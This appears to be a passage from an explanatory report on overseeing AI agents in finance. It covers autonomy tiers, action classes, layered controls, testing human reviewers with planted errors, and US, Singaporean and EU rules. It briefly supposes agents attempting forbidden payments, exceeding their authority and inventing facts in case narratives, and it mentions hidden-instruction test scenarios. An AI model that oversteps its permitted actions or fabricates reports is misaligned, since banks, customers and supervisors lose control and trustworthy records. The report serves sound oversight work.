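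That advantage depends on the false alarms being independent, which is as doubtful as it is for misses. All three checks may flag an honest customer who is shopping on holiday. If the checks always flagged the same honest payments, the vote would cost about 58,100, while blocking a payment whenever either of two checks flagged it would cost 53,000. A bank therefore needs to measure how much its false alarms overlap before deciding how to combine its checks.

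A later check can also make people less careful about an earlier one. Knight and Leveson describe early proposals in N-version programming to accept less reliable individual programs because voting would catch the mistakes. One suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Staff can lower their standards without any such plan, as the recruiters with the better AI did.

An extra check can still help even if it makes the team somewhat careless. If the fraud score's miss rates double to 4% of type A and 36% of type B because the team relies on the rules to catch what the score misses, the two checks together miss 3.28% instead of 1.64%. That is still much better than the 10% that the original fraud score missed alone. But the team may not notice the decline if it looks only at losses after both checks. It could find out which check had got worse by recording what each would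 have decided alone and comparing those decisions with the labels when they arrive.

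## How supervisors and standard-setters bound an agent's authority

A bank can measure how often its own checks fail, but its board, business partners and supervisors also have to decide how much to trust an agent they didn't build. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for the evidence these groups need. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The team circulated the proposal as a working draft for comment in September 2026.

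In place of the question "Is this agent reliable?", a profile makes a claim that a test can disprove. The claim is that one deployment works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated actions and under stated controls. Its scope is

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O is the domain the agent operates in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it.

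Each part can fail separately. The claim about actions fails if the agent's login permits an action outside A⁺. The claim about controls fails if the bank's documents describe a control that the running software lacks, as happened with QuantAgent's missing stop-loss.

A profile covers a single deployment, meaning a particular model version with its surrounding software, tools, login credentials and owner. A bank that moves an agent from test data to live accounts needs a new profile, even if the product is the same.

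### Autonomy tiers

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | A person is already doing the task | Summarises an earnings call for an analyst |
| T1 | Helps with one step at a time, on request | The person | Drafts an email that a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, with a person approving every material action | The person | Prepares a loan application, pausing before each change to the bank's records |
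| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | The person, after a handover | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates the rest |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

If a bank hasn't specified an agent's limits or fallback, the agent is "unprofiled". The bank then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

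A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention, as people monitoring a competent system tend to do.

### Actions, domains and controls

The twelve action classes run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Class | Action | Can the bank undo it? |
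|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read or analyse data | Nothing to undo |
| A3, A4 | Draft something for a person, or recommend a decision | Yes |
| A5 | Write internal notes | Yes |
| A6 | Close a case or merge code | Partly |
| A7 | Contact a customer or another outsider | With difficulty |
| A8 | Hold a payment or block a card | Partly |
| A9 | Move funds | No |
| A10 | File a regulatory report | No, and it has legal effect |
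| A11 | Change permissions or infrastructure | No, and it can create further risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them credentials | It extends what the agents can do |

Judged by its actions alone, an autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Reading sensitive data can still be risky, so the profile records data sensitivity separately. For a group of agents, the profile also covers what they can do together, such as adding a payee and then paying it.

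An agent's domain includes its use case, customers, data, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible use cases in finance, from mortgage origination to claims handling. An agent should recognise a request outside its domain and stop. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle a margin call, which is a broker's demand for more collateral.

The draft lists 55 controls in six layers. The model layer includes writing out a plan before acting, and the tool layer includes spending caps and restricted logins. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, provides approval steps and logs. The environment layer isolates the agent and can reverse its changes. The other two layers apply only to groups of agents and to platforms on which staff build agents.

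A profile records which controls the bank has chosen and tests whether they work, but doesn't prescribe them. Hsu and colleagues want the layers tested together, but their list of standard measurements omits how often two layers miss the same failure. A bank needs to know this before it relies on both.

### Three levels of evidence

At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

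The tier, domain, actions and controls each get their own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an assessor has verified the permitted actions and the bank has tested the tier and controls, but the evidence for the domain comes only from documents, the headline level is 1. This prevents strong evidence about one part of the claim from hiding weak evidence about another.

An independent assessor can run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden, changing test cases. This makes results comparable across banks but less informative about how the agent behaves in any one bank's systems.

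Some requirements are "floors", which an agent must meet no matter how well it performs on average. An agent that handles 99.9% of cases perfectly would still fail if it attempted a forbidden payment.

A profile expires after a set period, or sooner if the deployment changes significantly. Changes that would normally void it include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and a software or model update that could alter the tested behaviour. For example, if a vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

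Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that a bank should renew an agent's authority after any material change, instead of approving the agent only once. In an experiment with credit data, a routine model refresh changed an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation didn't account for it. AI providers can also update the models they host when the bank has changed nothing.

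Testing every agent separately may be impractical. At the US bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform, with limits that its software enforces on every agent. Each agent's profile can then rely on those limits. If any agent breaches them, the profiles of all agents on the platform become void. That is a sensible response to a shared fault, but it also means one mistaken claim about the platform undermines every profile that depends on it.

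### An agent that triages money-laundering alerts

One of the draft's two worked examples is a T2 agent that investigates money-laundering alerts about retail customers. It may analyse data, draft a narrative and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case. The agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system records the evidence behind its work.

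The profile covers two kinds of suspicious activity: rapid movement of funds, and structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid reporting requirements. Suppose a customer makes ten cash deposits of $9,500, each just under the $10,000 threshold for US banks to report cash. The agent can retrieve the deposits, check them against the bank's guidance, draft a description of them and recommend escalation. It must not close the case, file a report, freeze the account or contact the customer.

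If the payments instead suggest that a company is laundering money through false trade invoices, the agent should stop, because trade-based laundering is outside its domain, as are terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and complex shell companies. The profile lasts for one month, or until a material change.

The floors forbid the agent from inventing facts in the narrative or attempting certain actions, such as filing a report. A bank can check these without knowing whether the customer was laundering money. It is much harder to test whether the agent's recommendations are right, and an agent could meet every floor and still recommend closing the wrong cases.

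Even a minimum standard needs enough tests to catch rare failures. An agent that invents a fact in 2% of its narratives has about a 13% chance of passing 100 tests without inventing one, but only about a 0.2% chance of passing 300. Hsu and colleagues leave the number of test runs as an open research question.

### Testing the people who approve

The alert agent is T2 only if analysts actually consider its recommendations, so the bank has to examine how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the logs consistently show that analysts accept proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, even if it is still configured as T2. It would then need different tests, including tests of how accurately it asks for help and how quickly a person can take over competently.

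It can be hard to tell from logs alone whether an analyst is checking an agent's proposals. Suppose an analyst rejects none of 1,000 proposals. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a careful analyst would have rejected about 20, so this one almost certainly isn't checking. But if the agent is wrong only 0.1% of the time, even a perfect analyst would have a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject.

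Planted errors are more informative. The bank occasionally inserts materially incorrect proposals and records how often reviewers catch them. The system intercepts these proposals before they can take effect. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%.

A one-month profile may not allow a test of that size. In a queue the size of OCBC's, about 300 alerts a month, 100 planted errors would make up a quarter of the total, and analysts would soon learn to look for them. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, the test would probably overstate how many real mistakes analysts catch.

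Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests need calibration and that staff need protections, including from being punished for their results. They also ask whether the tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. No results are available yet.

### Missing field results and adaptive opponents

The draft has no results from real deployments, and the alert agent is an illustration. The proposed programme would first test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Later steps would measure how much effort profiles take to produce and look for surprises, such as permissions broader than the bank's policy allows. The most important test would be whether agents with stronger profiles have fewer serious incidents, which Hsu and colleagues list as a research question.

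The draft also doesn't adequately address criminals who adapt between tests. Its test scenarios include hostile inputs and hidden instructions, and the hidden cases in the shared benchmark would keep changing. But nearly all the changes that void a profile are changes to the bank's own system. If launderers find a way past the alert agent three days after the bank issues a one-month profile, the profile could remain formally valid for nearly another four weeks.

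A bank could add its own triggers, such as suspending a profile when investigators confirm a new tactic or when a random audit finds more errors than the profile allows. Those triggers would still depend on someone noticing the attack.

Banks and vendors also have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and they produce the evidence for Levels 1 and 2 themselves. The rules for choosing independent assessors and handling their conflicts of interest are still undecided. A profile doesn't cover fairness, so a lending agent could pass while wrongly refusing one group of applicants more often than another.

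### US guidance for banks and examiners

Hsu and colleagues want profiles to help fill a gap in US guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued on 17 April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for those systems themselves.

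SR 26-2 also leaves out fixed rules that aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a US bank copied OCBC's system, the guidance would cover the decision trees that choose the alerts but not the language model that explains them. It would probably exclude many of the if-then rules that investigators write to block card payments.

SR 26-2 addresses drift through ongoing monitoring of the models within its scope. Banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, and compare its predictions with real outcomes. They may need to adjust or rebuild a model that has deteriorated. The guidance doesn't set a fixed schedule. It notes that the comparison depends on the available data, but outcome data often don't exist for money-laundering alerts.

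SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge" from objective experts with enough skill, independence and influence to get a model changed. Their job is closer to an auditor's than an approver's, because they examine the model instead of approving individual decisions.

The guidance is not enforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

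The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework published on 4 November, gives its examiners more guidance. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Hsu and colleagues' action classes reflect the same idea.

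According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework distinguishes between a person who approves an action before it happens and one who monitors the system and can intervene. It suggests reassessing an agent after material changes and watching for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. But the law firm stresses that the framework doesn't set expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

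State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published similar material: questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Singapore's guidelines and runtime checks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) includes agents in its general guidance on AI. It issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

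The AI risk management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed in November 2025 set out expectations for boards, risk management, staff capabilities and controls throughout a system's life (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). Those controls included human oversight, monitoring after launch and change management. MAS guidelines aren't law, but a firm that ignores them can expect MAS to consider that when assessing the firm's risks.

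MAS and industry partners also published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. It is for agents that can act on their own, for example by making payments or submitting trading orders. Under the framework, a system checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and the level of risk before an action takes effect. It can let the action proceed or send it to a person, and it records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

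SAFR is more specific than the Guidelines about when human review happens, but it is voluntary. MAS doesn't treat it as regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

Checking each action can stop an agent from exceeding its authority, but may not reveal drift. A bank's trading agent could choose slightly worse trades every month while staying within its limits, so the bank would also need to monitor results over time.

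### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law passed in 2024, classifies uses of AI by risk and places its heaviest duties on high-risk ones. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A credit model must therefore meet requirements that a card fraud model doesn't, even though the fraud model can also shut out an honest customer. Buying or trading on someone's behalf isn't on the high-risk list.

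The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A lender that uses such a system has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

To catch drift, developers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after they put it on the market, and lenders must monitor it in use. If the system keeps learning, its developer must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. This risk is relevant to credit models, which learn mainly from the applicants they approve.

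Hsu and colleagues object that the Act requires human oversight without defining levels of autonomy, and that it classifies uses without measuring how reliable a deployed agent is. A lender could give a trained person an override button and still not know whether that person notices the agent's mistakes. The lender could get some evidence by planting errors and checking whether the person catches them.

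The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit scoring until as late as December 2027.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

Supporters of principles argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that generative AI is changing too fast for a fixed framework, but banks remain responsible for governing it. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong favours principles because institutions can apply them in proportion to their risks as AI evolves. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, believes that examiners already have some of the tools they need (*Bank examiners already have a good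 template for regulating AI*, 2026).

Some officials want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of US state attorneys general wants Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

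Hsu and colleagues take a position between the two. They want a common way to describe and test agents, but would leave the choice of controls to banks and regulators. They warn that if a serious incident happens before such a standard exists, regulators may respond with poorly targeted rules that hold back useful agents.

TD Bank's failures support parts of both arguments. Its Zelle rules were precise but ineffective, and writing similar dollar limits into regulation could cause the same problem whenever a new payment method appears. But TD had considerable freedom to design its own monitoring, and it used that freedom to keep costs down.

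A supervisor could instead specify what banks must measure and let them choose how to detect crime. It might require them to report the share of payments they monitor, the error rate in random audits and how often approvers catch planted errors. The UK's reimbursement rule also lets banks choose their methods, but gives them a financial reason to choose well.
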